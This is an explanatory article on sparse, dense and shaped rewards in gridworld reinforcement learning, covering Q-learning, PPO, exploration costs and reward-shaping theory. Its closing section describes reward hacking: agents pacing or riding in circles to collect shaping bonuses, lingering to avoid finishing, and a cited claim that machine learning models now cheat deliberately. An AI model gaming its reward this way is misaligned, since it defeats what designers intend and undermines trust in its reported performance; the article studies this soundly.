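# Sparse and dense rewards in gridworld reinforcement learning: learning speed and the exploitation of shaping rewards

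## Gridworlds, rewards and three ways to measure success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high total of numerical reward. The designer decides which events to reward. In a navigation task, the simplest choice is to reward only reaching the goal, but an agent that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to get there, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. Extra rewards along the way can speed up learning, but they can also change what the agent learns to do, because it now earns reward for behaviour other than reaching the goal. Much of the research on this trade-off uses gridworlds, which are small enough for a person to work out the best behaviour by hand and compare it with what the agent learned.

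### The gridworld as a decision problem

A gridworld is a two-dimensional board of cells in which an agent occupies one cell at a time. In the usual version, the agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Formally, a gridworld is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The state must include everything that affects what happens next. The agent's cell is enough on an empty board, but if there is a movable box, the state must also include the box's position.

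Play divides into episodes. An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, such as the goal or a lava cell, or when it hits a time limit, and then the board resets. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent must find a policy with the highest expected return. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. With the action values of the best policy, the agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in every state.

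In an open 5×5 grid, the start is in one corner and the goal is in the opposite corner, 8 steps away. The reward is 1 on the step that enters the goal and 0 on every other step, and γ = 0.95. Each of the 70 shortest routes has return 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.698, because the reward comes on the eighth step and the first step is not discounted. A route with one step in the wrong direction needs another to undo it, so it takes 10 steps and has return 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.630. An agent that never reaches the goal gets 0. More generally, in a cell d steps from the goal, the value of moving closer under the best policy is 0.95^(d−1). Shorter routes have higher returns here only because of discounting. With γ = 1, a route of 8 steps and a route of 800 would both have return 1.

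### Two ways to learn a policy

Q-learning stores a table with one estimated value for every pair of state and action. The 5×5 grid has 24 cells where the agent can act and 4 actions, so the table has 96 entries. After each step the algorithm changes a single entry, the one for the state s and action a that the agent just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s', b)]

where r is the reward received, the maximum runs over the actions b available in the next state s', and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The old estimate moves part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest current estimate, but it must sometimes try others, commonly by moving at random with a small probability. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the action values of the best policy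 with probability 1. The proof needs bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and endless repetition of every action in every state. It puts no bound on how long convergence takes, and most of the trouble with goal-only rewards lies there.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, works without a table. A neural network takes in what the agent observes and puts out a probability for each action, while a second estimate, V(s), predicts the return from the current state. Several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps. For each step the algorithm then computes an advantage A, a measure of how much better things went than V predicted, built up from the differences r + γV(s') − V(s). Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers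 that of actions with negative advantage, in several passes over the same batch of experience. To keep those passes from pushing the policy too far, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was when the agent gathered the data, the objective gives no credit for a further increase. The clipping matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the change.

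### MiniGrid and the AI Safety Gridworlds

Many of the experiments use one of two suites of environments. The first, MiniGrid, is an open-source library that *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes as a base for goal-oriented tasks. Its boards contain walls, keys, doors, balls and goals. The agent faces one direction at a time and has seven actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done), so it has to turn around before it can go back. It often sees only a small patch of the board, which makes the problem partially observable, meaning that two different states can produce the same observation. By default, the reward is zero until the agent completes its mission.

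In MiniGrid's crossing tasks, a line of obstacles with a single gap separates the start from the goal. The obstacles are walls in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode. According to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for success and 0 for failure. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses a 9×9 version with a limit of 324 steps, so an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives about 0.94.

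The second suite, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), uses boards of at most 10×10 cells to illustrate eight safety problems, including side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration. Episodes last at most 100 steps. On boards with a goal cell, entering it gives a reward of 50, and by default every step gives a reward of −1. The suite is distinctive because every board also has a second scoring rule, the performance function, which captures what the designer wants and which the agent never observes. Leike and colleagues call a problem a robustness problem if the two rules agree and a specification problem if they differ.

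### Sparse, dense, shaped and misspecified rewards

The task reward is the original reward that defines the task. A sparse reward is zero or constant at almost every step and informative only at rare events, such as reaching the goal. A constant −1 per step therefore counts as sparse. A dense reward gives information about the agent's progress at most steps. A shaping reward F is a reward that a designer adds to the task reward to speed up learning, so the agent trains on their sum. One family, potential-based shaping, computes F from the change in a number Φ(s) assigned to each state. A reward is misspecified if maximising it does not produce the performance the designer intended.

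A reward can be sparse in two senses. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call a reward spatially sparse when few actions earn much, and temporally sparse when the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions. In their mathematical model, an agent picks a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending up close to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and does not grow with the number of time steps. This result may not carry over to gridworlds, because the moves in the model add up, so a later move can correct any earlier one, while an agent that steps into lava cannot recover. The goal-only reward on the 5×5 grid is sparse in both senses, since only one of the 25 cells gives a reward and an agent needs at least eight steps to reach it.

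A reward's density is separate from its correctness. The four examples below draw on Leike and colleagues and on Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, except on the board with the box. None of the examples uses discounting.

| | Maximising it gives the intended behaviour | Maximising it gives something else |
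|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | −1 for every step until the goal. The return is minus the number of steps, so the best policy takes a shortest route. | +50 at the goal and −1 per step, on a board where the shorter route pushes a box into a position it can't come back from. The designer wanted the longer route, which keeps the box movable. |
| **Dense** | 0 for a step closer to the goal, −1 for bumping into the edge, −2 for a step away. The return is the starting distance minus the number of steps. | +1 for a step closer to the goal, 0 otherwise. On the 5×5 grid, going back and forth between two cells for 100 steps earns 50; walking to the goal earns 8. |

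The dense reward on the left, −1 per step plus the reduction in distance to the goal, is a simple example of potential-based shaping. Knox classes a similar reward, 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for anything else, as misaligned, even though its best policy on the open grid is still a shortest route. Its return counts wrong moves instead of time, so a bump, which wastes one step, is penalised as much as a step away, which wastes two. Knox's standard is that a reward should rank outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as the human stakeholder does. The slides give an example in which a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. That order is right, but a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the agent would choose it over staying parked. The definition of misspecification used above is weaker, since it depends only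 on what the best policy does.

A dense reward can hinder learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents on a grid with an invisible path, where a step off the path sends the agent back but doesn't change the path. They compared five network designs with memory, ten runs each. With a reward of 1 for success only, and no exploration bonus, success rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.20. Adding 0.1 for forward progress along the path raised them to between 0.26 and 0.75. A third version gave equally frequent but tiny rewards for re-entering cells the agent already knew. Success fell to between 0.02 and 0.07, so what the rewards were for mattered far more than how often they came. The best policy had not changed, because collecting the tiny rewards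 forever is worth at most about 0.16, compared with 1 for success.

### Learning speed, final success and intended performance

Learning speed is the first of three measures. It can be measured as the number of training steps an agent needs to reach a threshold success rate; Khabibullaev and Dandekar use 50% and 80%. Another option is the area under the success curve (AUC), which is the average success rate over training and runs from 0 to 1. The AUC is defined even for runs that never reach the threshold, but it mixes speed with the level reached. An agent that jumps from 0 to 100% success halfway through training has an AUC of 0.5, and so does one that stays at 50% throughout. For example, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents trained on LavaCrossing with the unshaped reward and the standard 7×7 view had a mean AUC of 0.56 and a mean final success rate of 0.76, and one run in ten never learned.

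The second measure is final success on the task reward, with any shaping switched off for the test. It can rank methods differently from learning speed. On 49 Atari games, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms. Scored by average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18. Scored on the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. The two measures can also differ when the reward varies instead of the algorithm. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is not a gridworld study, trained an agent to reach a target orientation. With a sparse reward of −1 per step and 100 at the target, the agent learned more slowly than with a dense reward but performed as well by the end. Had the researchers stopped training early, the slower learning would have looked like lower final success.

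The third measure is the gap between the reward an agent earns and its intended performance. This needs a separate score for what the designer wants, such as the hidden performance function of Leike and colleagues. Sometimes the gap can be found by subtraction. On the board with the box, performance is the reward minus 10 if the box ends up in a corner and minus 5 if it ends up against a wall. In other environments the two scores have different units, so honest reporting requires both. In the Boat Race, for example, performance counts progress round the track, but an agent can collect reward without completing a lap. The two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly by the performance functions of the specification problems.

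The alignment cost of a shaping reward is how much it lowers the agent's expected score on the second or third measure. It equals J(π) − J(π_F), where J is the expected score on either measure, π is the policy an agent learns from the task reward alone, and π_F is the policy it learns with shaping after the same amount of training. The difference is negative when shaping helps. Slow learning is not itself an alignment cost, but it can look like one when the training budget is short. The cost also excludes faults that exist without shaping. If the task reward is misspecified, the unshaped agent may score just as badly on intended performance, and the task reward is then at fault.

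None of this can be computed unless the task reward and the shaping reward are kept in separate functions, and in practice they often aren't. Knox and co-workers examined in full eight papers on autonomous driving with shaped rewards and found that none explicitly described which part was the true reward and which was shaping. Knox recommends writing an aligned, unshaped reward first, adding any shaping as a second function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat or falls, the agent is getting better at collecting shaping rewards but not at the task.

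## Why a goal-only reward is slow to learn from, and how extra rewards help

A designer who follows Knox's advice and writes an aligned, unshaped reward first will often end up with a reward only for reaching the goal. Such a reward is easy to specify correctly, but learning from it is slow. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse and delayed rewards among the "central obstacles" to efficient learning. The agent must first find the goal by chance. It must then work out which of its earlier moves helped, and simple algorithms do this one cell at a time.

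### Finding the goal by chance

Picture a corridor with the start at a closed end and the goal n steps away. All action values are zero, so the agent moves forward or back with probability ½ each, except in the start cell, where it can only move forward. Let e_k be the expected number of steps it takes to get from the cell k steps along the corridor to the next one. In the start cell, e₀ = 1. Anywhere else, half the time the agent moves forward at once. The other half it moves back, needs e_(k−1) steps on average to return, and then faces the same problem again:

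e_k = 1 + ½(e_(k−1) + e_k), which gives e_k = e_(k−1) + 2 = 2k + 1

The expected number of steps to the goal is the sum of the expected steps from each cell to the next, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n². This is 64 steps for n = 8 and 2,500 for n = 50, while an agent that walks straight to the goal takes only n steps. If the agent can also waste steps by bumping into the closed end, the sum becomes n² + n, or 72 and 2,550. On the open 5×5 grid the goal is also 8 steps away, but a random agent takes about 107 steps on average because it has more cells to wander into.

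These numbers are fairly low because a wrong move in the corridor sets the agent back only one step. Suppose instead that every wrong move sends the agent back to the start. It then needs n correct moves in a row, which takes 2^(n+1) − 2 steps on average, or 510 for n = 8 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for n = 50. A lava board falls in between, since a wrong step loses all progress only in the cells next to the lava. Theorists mostly study the worst case. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) points out that theory predicts exponential learning times for random exploration in that case, yet practical algorithms often explore at random anyway. Whether random exploration works depends on the board's layout at least as much as on its size.

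Tasks with a key and a door are much closer to the bad case. In MiniGrid's DoorKey task, a locked door separates the agent from the goal, and the key lies on the agent's side. The agent has to stand in front of the key, face it and choose "pick up", one of seven actions. Then it has to carry the key to the door, face the door, choose "toggle" and find the goal. An agent that picks its actions at random can also easily lose its progress. It drops the key one time in seven whenever the cell in front of it is free, so the chance that it still holds the key after 20 such steps is (6/7)²⁰, or less than 5%. A time limit makes this worse, because all the stages must succeed within one episode and their probabilities multiply. If a random agent has a one in ten chance of getting the key in time, and the same chance of then opening the door and of then reaching the goal, it succeeds in one episode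 out of a thousand and gets no reward in the other 999. A modest increase in board size can therefore make an easy task very hard. PPO with a goal-only reward succeeds in 99.8% of episodes on the 5×5 DoorKey board and in 2.3% on the 8×8 board.

### Carrying the value back

Reaching the goal once teaches a Q-learning agent very little, because the algorithm updates only one Q-value per step. In the first successful episode, only the last step gives a reward, and every earlier update combines a reward of zero with a next value of zero. In the second successful episode, the cell two steps from the goal leads to a cell with a positive value, so its Q-value changes too. The table shows the value of moving forward in the last four cells of the corridor, for a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1.

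| Successful episodes | 1 step from goal | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.857 |

Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher value and chooses at random when the two tie. After k successes, it walks straight to the goal from any of the last k cells, but it still has to reach the first of them by chance. The next episode therefore takes, on average, (n − k)² random steps plus k direct ones. Over n episodes, this comes to 232 steps for the corridor of length 8 and 44,150 for the corridor of length 50. Finding the goal for the first time takes only 2,500 of those 44,150 steps. An agent that also explores at random sometimes moves the value back more than one cell in an episode, because it can leave the cells that already have values and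 re-enter them.

A lower learning rate also makes the first value to reach a distant state much smaller. If α = 0.1, the first nonzero value at a distance of d steps is 0.1^d × 0.95^(d−1), which is about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at eight steps. That is enough to break a tie in an exact table, but ordinary errors will be much larger once moves have random results or a neural network stores the values. PPO has less trouble with the delay because its advantages add up the differences from many later steps, so a single success can raise the probability of actions far back along the route. That success also raises the probability of the pointless detours, and adding up differences doesn't help the agent find the goal in the first place.

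A dense reward can remove both delays. One such reward is −1 per step plus the reduction in distance to the goal, which gives 0 for a step forward in the corridor and −2 for a step back. If the table starts at zero, one step back lowers that action's value to −2, below the 0 of moving forward, and the agent never repeats it in that cell. The agent therefore makes at most one wrong move per cell during training. It reaches a goal 50 steps away within 148 steps on its first attempt and has almost nothing left to learn after that.

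### Step costs and starting values

An agent can get much of the benefit without any information about where the goal is. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied the worst-case time Q-learning takes to reach a goal when every action has a fixed result. Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no prior knowledge needs exponential time for many such problems unless someone extends the algorithm. They showed that a small change to the reward or the starting values is enough to avoid exponential time.

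Suppose the value table starts at zero and the agent takes an action that doesn't reach the goal. With a goal-only reward and γ = 0.95, the new value is 0 + 0.95 × 0 = 0, so the agent has no record of having tried the action and keeps wandering at random. With a reward of −1 per step, the new value is −1 + 0.95 × 0 = −1. Untried actions still have the value 0, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action will choose one of them next.

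A penalty for every action can limit how long the search for the goal takes. In Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map*, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every action, starts with all action values at zero, keeps no map and always takes the action with the highest value. In a world with n states, it reaches the goal in at most a constant times n³ steps. The paper also describes a world in which any method that starts without knowledge can need n³/6 − n/6 steps, or 2,600 steps with 25 states, so in general no such method has a worst case that grows more slowly than n³. Each state in that world has one action that leads forward and many that lead back to earlier states, and an unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first. Gridworlds are easier to search because each cell has only a few actions. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022)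 gives the bound as |A||S|², the number of actions times the square of the number of states, again up to a constant.

Keeping a map can still save many steps. Koenig and Simmons describe a variant that explores new actions in the same order as Q-learning but takes the shortest known path to each one. It is never slower than Q-learning if both break ties the same way. In one family of worlds with n states, Q-learning can need about n³/16 steps, while the variant never needs more than about 3n²/8. At 101 states, the exact formulas give 62,475 steps for Q-learning and 3,974 for the variant. A step cost keeps the agent from treating explored states as new, but the agent may still cross them many times.

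The other remedy, changing the starting values, is closely related. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that either remedy makes the problem tractable. With discounting, a step cost can even be equivalent to high starting values. For the agent with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and a table of zeros, dividing all the action values by 20 and adding 1 doesn't change which action is highest. The rescaled values follow the Q-learning rule for a different reward, 0.95 on entering the goal and 0 everywhere else, with a table that starts at 1. So the step cost works because it makes the starting values optimistic, meaning at least as high as anything the agent can achieve. If the table starts at −100 instead, the same step cost discourages exploration. The first action an agent tries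 in a cell gets −1 + 0.95 × (−100) = −96, which is higher than the value of any untried action, so the agent may repeat it for a long time. A designer with a rough idea of the distances can also build that into the starting values, which amounts to potential-based shaping.

These results cover only deterministic worlds. If moves sometimes fail, bad luck can push the estimated value of the best action below that of a worse one, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try the best action again. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a small constant learning rate makes this unlikely if the estimates start high enough. After any given update, the estimates are then, with high probability, at most a chosen ε below the true values.

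Another experiment compared starting values on a chain with an exit at each end, one worth 10 and hard to reach, the other worth 1 and easy to reach. Agents that started with zero or other low values soon settled on the exit worth 1, and took longer to find the better exit than an agent that acted purely at random. The agent with high starting values was faster, by a margin that grew exponentially with the length of the chain. But on another chain with a single goal, low but nonzero starting values did somewhat better, because the agent with high values first had to lower them.

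### The reward horizon

A step cost makes an agent's search efficient but doesn't remove the need to search. Laud's thesis, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), defines the reward horizon to measure how much a more informative reward can help. Roughly, it is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead before the rewards it sees are enough to pick a good action. More exactly, it is the smallest H for which the following holds in every state that some near-optimal policy visits: if an action is within ε of the best when only the rewards of the next H steps count, it is also within 2ε of the best over the whole task. The full definition allows a small probability of failure, δ in the first case and 2δ in the second.

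With a goal-only reward on the 5×5 grid, the agent must look 8 moves ahead to tell a good first move from a bad one, because every sequence of seven or fewer moves from the start earns zero. This number of moves is the horizon, H. With a reward of −1 per step plus the reduction in distance to the goal, the horizon is 1, because the agent can judge a move from its immediate reward. Laud analysed an algorithm that solves the H-step problem around each state it visits, fixes the best action there and moves on to the next state. Its learning time depends on the number of states within the horizon, not on the size of the whole grid. A longer horizon requires much more sampling, because the algorithm samples every possible H-step policy.

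A short horizon helps an agent learn whatever behaviour the total reward favours, even if that behaviour doesn't solve the task. For example, a reward of +1 for every step closer to the goal has a horizon of a few steps, but an agent can collect it by walking back and forth. Laud proved that shaping with a quantity he calls opportunity value always gives a horizon of 1 and leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. Opportunity value is the difference between how much the agent could earn from the next state and from the current one under the best policy. A designer who could compute it would therefore already have solved the task.

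### Laud's gridworld experiments

Laud tested these ideas on a 100×100 grid where the agent had to get from the lower left corner to the upper right, at least 198 steps away. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent received −1 per step and a little over 645 at the goal, so a shortest route had a return of about zero with γ = 0.99. It used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and chose the action with the highest value 90% of the time. Each learning curve averaged 100 runs. The penalty of −1 per step gave even the unshaped agent the kind of help that Koenig and Simmons describe.

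In the first experiment, Laud varied the horizon, H. He divided the grid into diagonal bands, each H steps wide counted from the start, and used a potential that stayed level inside each band and was set to the true value of the state at the band's edge. The agent therefore had to cross a whole band before the shaping reward reflected its progress. Every increase in H from 1 to 10 slowed learning, and at H = 198 the agent learned about as slowly as with no shaping. Laud counted a run as finished when three policies in a row averaged under 300 steps to the goal, which took about 800,000 actions with a horizon of 12 and about 3.5 million with a horizon of 34. The curve of learning time against horizon becomes flatter at a horizon of about 100, where the bands reach the far walls of the grid. Beyond that point, a longer horizon adds fewer new states, and the agent also earns a much larger reward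 for crossing a band. The experiment therefore changes more than the horizon, although the trend at short horizons is hard to explain by anything else.

The second experiment used opportunity value itself, multiplied by 1, 2 or 10. To make learning harder, Laud started the table with random values between −75 and 75. After two million actions, all three shaped agents were within a few hundred steps of the best possible performance. The unshaped agent still took more than 5,000 steps to reach the goal, and it needed about 19 million actions to get below 5,000. The agents with larger multiples corrected the bad starting values faster.

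Both experiments gave the agent the true state values, so they show the most that shaping could do. The other three experiments gave it progressively less of the solution. In one, Laud gave the true values only on diagonals spaced 1, 4, 7 or 10 steps apart and a potential of −35 everywhere else. All four spacings worked better than no shaping, and closer spacing worked better. When the diagonals were far apart, random slips often left the agent just off a diagonal even though it had chosen good actions. The shaping reward then penalized it, and it needed extra training to recover.

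In the fourth experiment, Laud guessed the potentials. He placed subgoals along the left and top walls, with potentials that rose by 35 for every step from the start, and set the potential to zero everywhere else. To his surprise, the agent learned about as quickly as it had with exact values on the diagonals. But with subgoals every four steps, performance got slightly worse late in training. Laud suspected that the subgoals on the left wall were drawing the agent the wrong way.

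The last experiment started with all potentials at zero and raised them during training, using only the advice that moving up or right is good. The agent finished in about 800,000 actions. When the advice included only one of the two directions, it needed about 3.5 million. This is the most encouraging result for a designer, because the advice takes one sentence to write and requires no knowledge of the values. However, the advice is correct in every cell of an empty grid, but would not be in a maze.

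### When a hint provably saves samples

Laud's experiments show gains on one grid, with one learning algorithm. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyse mathematically how hints can reduce exploration in other problems. They point out that even the best general exploration methods must visit every state at least once in the worst case. Doing better requires knowledge of the particular task. In their analysis, this knowledge is a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state. The guess may be wrong, but there must be a factor β ≥ 1 such that the true value V*(s) is at most βṼ(s) in every state.

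Gupta and colleagues build this guess into the UCBVI algorithm instead of adding it to the reward. UCBVI counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus to the value of the rarely tried ones. Their version makes the bonus proportional to the guess, so that it explores states with low guesses less, and caps every estimated state value at βṼ(s).

The cap lets the agent ignore parts of the board. Suppose the best policy earns 40 from the current cell, and an action with no immediate reward leads to a cell where the cap is 36. That action can't be the best one, even if the agent has seen little of what lies beyond it. After a limited number of tries, the action's estimated value drops below 40, and the agent stops taking it. The agent also stops visiting any cell it could only have reached that way. The number of tries this takes grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin,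 here 4, so the cap helps little when the margin is small.

The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total return the agent gives up by not following the best policy from the beginning. The main term of the bound is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

H β Ṽ_max √(|S_remain| |A| T)

Here H is the length of an episode, not Laud's horizon, Ṽ_max is the largest guess, |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. S_remain, the set of states that can't be ruled out using the hint, replaces the full set of states in the usual bound. A hint can therefore help both by excluding many states and by keeping βṼ_max well below H, which the usual analysis has to use when nothing is known about the values.

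The algorithm was tested on small mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The hints were the true values multiplied by a random factor in each state. The largest gains came in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and only the left side leads to the goal. The gains were much smaller in a single corridor, because all exploration there leads towards the goal anyway. Capping the values usually helped more than scaling the bonus, and using both worked best. In an open grid, only very bad hints did much harm, but in corridors bad hints slowed learning considerably because the agent has few other ways to the goal.

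The result is useful but doesn't carry over directly to the usual kind of shaping. In the setting it covers, the agent maximises only the task reward, so it has no extra reward to collect. A designer who adds a shaping reward to Q-learning or PPO gets neither this protection nor the bound.

### Computing a reward that is fast to learn from

Sowerby and colleagues fixed the behaviour they wanted and asked which reward would teach it fastest. Their first test used a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, where moves sometimes slip sideways. They generated about 10 million random reward functions and kept the 5,000 or so whose best policy was the target policy. Then they ran Q-learning on each for 10,000 steps and counted how often the highest-valued action was the right one. The counts varied widely, although every reward had the same best policy.

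Two properties of a reward might explain how fast an agent learns from it. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If it is small, the agent needs very accurate estimates to tell the two actions apart. The subjective discount measures how far ahead the agent needs to look. It is the smallest discount factor γ̃ for which the target policy stays the best one at every discount factor between γ̃ and the real γ. If a reward has a subjective discount of 0.2, for example, the target policy would still be the best one for an agent that counted a reward two steps away at only 4% of its size. The subjective discount is similar to Laud's horizon, but it measures the weight on later rewards instead of the number of steps. On the random rewards, a low subjective discount predicted fast learning well, though imperfectly.

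Both properties fit into a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the rewards for the features of a state, each between −1 and 1, and a margin δ. The program maximises δ while requiring the target action to beat every other action by at least δ in every state, with both γ and γ̃. A binary search then finds the lowest workable subjective discount γ̃. On the lava grid, this method gave rewards of −0.0223 per step, +0.6119 at the goal and −1 for lava, in place of the textbook −0.04, +1 and −1. Q-learning chose the right action 88,364 times in 100,000 steps with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the old ones, a modest improvement. Learning was fastest at an intermediate value of γ̃, not the lowest possible one.

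The differences were larger on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. A reward of 1 at the goal gives an action gap of 0.0024. The gap is smallest at the start, where the goal is worth 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049 and a wasted step reduces that by 5%. With −1 per step instead, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end of the walk, discounted to 0.95⁵⁹, so the gap is 0.0485. The program picked a combination of +1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, which has a gap of 0.0509. As Sowerby and colleagues expected, the combination and the step penalty performed about equally well, and both did better than the goal reward. But the larger gap may not be the reason. On this chain the step penalty is the goal reward multiplied by 20 and shifted, and multiplying all rewards by a constant makes no difference to a Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero. The shift makes those initial zeros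 optimistic, which alone could explain the result.

That explanation fits the comparisons between dense rewards less well. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the chain, one every three states. In one version, every subgoal had a reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for the states between them. The subjective discount was 0.951, no lower than the chain's own discount factor, and the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Equal rewards make each subgoal slightly attractive but give the agent no reason to prefer the next subgoal to the previous one. When the program chose the subgoal rewards, they rose towards the goal, the subjective discount fell to 0.823 and the agent learned much faster.

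Finally, they gave every state its own reward. The program's solution had a subjective discount of 0.213. Its rewards form a sawtooth, because a steady climb over 60 states would need very small steps to stay between −1 and 1. All of them are negative except at the goal, so the agent can't do better by stopping along the way. For comparison, they picked another reward that is also nonzero in every state and has the same best policy, but has an action gap close to zero. The agent learned much more slowly from it. When the values of two actions differ by a thousandth, an error of a thousandth in one table entry can reverse the agent's choice, and early in training most entries are off by far more than that.

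## How added rewards can make the goal not worth reaching

Sowerby and colleagues compared rewards that all had the same best policy. A bonus added by hand can change the best policy, and then even an agent that learns perfectly will do the wrong thing. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) warns that the agent's performance on the true reward can become arbitrarily bad. On a small grid, a designer can calculate how large a bonus has to be to change the best policy. The examples below use the open 5×5 grid again, with the goal 8 steps from the start, a reward of 1 for entering the goal and γ = 0.95.

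### Circling

Suppose the agent gets a bonus b for every step that brings it closer to the goal and pays nothing for stepping away. In a cell next to the goal, it can enter, which pays 1 + b and ends the episode. It can also step back, return, collect b and do the same again. The first bonus comes on the second step, so pacing back and forth forever is worth γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb/(1 − γ²). The agent does better by never entering when

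γb/(1 − γ²) > 1 + b, which gives b > (1 − γ²)/(γ + γ² − 1) ≈ 0.114

Eight bonuses of this size add up to about 0.9, which is less than the reward for the goal, so a designer who checks only the direct route will see nothing wrong.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Balancing needed no shaping. The agent was punished only when the bicycle fell over, and it took about 500 falls to learn (Randløv, 1998, in the Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*). For the ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for heading the right way, with no matching penalty for heading the wrong way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap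 that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

Later accounts often place these circles around the goal. One example is *ELLA* (2021), which describes a method that rewards an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder one. But the original passage, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, puts the circles around the starting point. This makes sense because the agent can collect a one-sided bonus anywhere, so it may never have come near the goal.

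Klassen's slides also contain a smaller version of the problem, with four positions in a row, a reward of −1 per step, 100 for reaching the goal and no discounting. Adding 3 for every step toward the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1, so going forward and back gains 1. In general, this loop gains reward whenever the bonus is more than twice the step penalty. The 100 at the goal doesn't prevent this, since an agent with unlimited time can always increase its total by repeating the loop before finishing.

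Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the bicycle problem on a 20×20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The goal was in the far corner, and the agent got a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, with γ = 0.99. It learned with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, in 50 runs of 100 episodes each. Its performance got worse as training went on because it learned to keep collecting the bonus. With this discount factor, the reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 49 to make moving back and forth no better than finishing. The required reward may be higher, because the bonus depended only on the action. If a move into the edge leaves the agent where it is, the agent could earn 1 at every step by pushing against a wall, and the goal reward would have to be more than 99.

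*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists a boat that speeds in circles among the early, simple exploits and describes how machine learning models have since begun to cheat deliberately.

### Lingering

An extra reward can keep the agent from finishing even if it has nothing to do with direction. Suppose the agent receives c on every step, including the last, perhaps as a reward for staying out of danger. Entering the goal now pays 1 + c, and staying on the board forever pays c/(1 − γ). Staying is better when

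c/(1 − γ) > 1 + c, which gives c > (1 − γ)/γ ≈ 0.053

The threshold is the same at any distance from the goal, because the agent also collects c on the way there. MiniGrid's default reward is even easier to outweigh. With a limit of 324 steps, each extra step lowers the reward for success by 0.9/324, or about 0.0028. Without discounting, an agent that collects more than that per step gains by delaying the goal.

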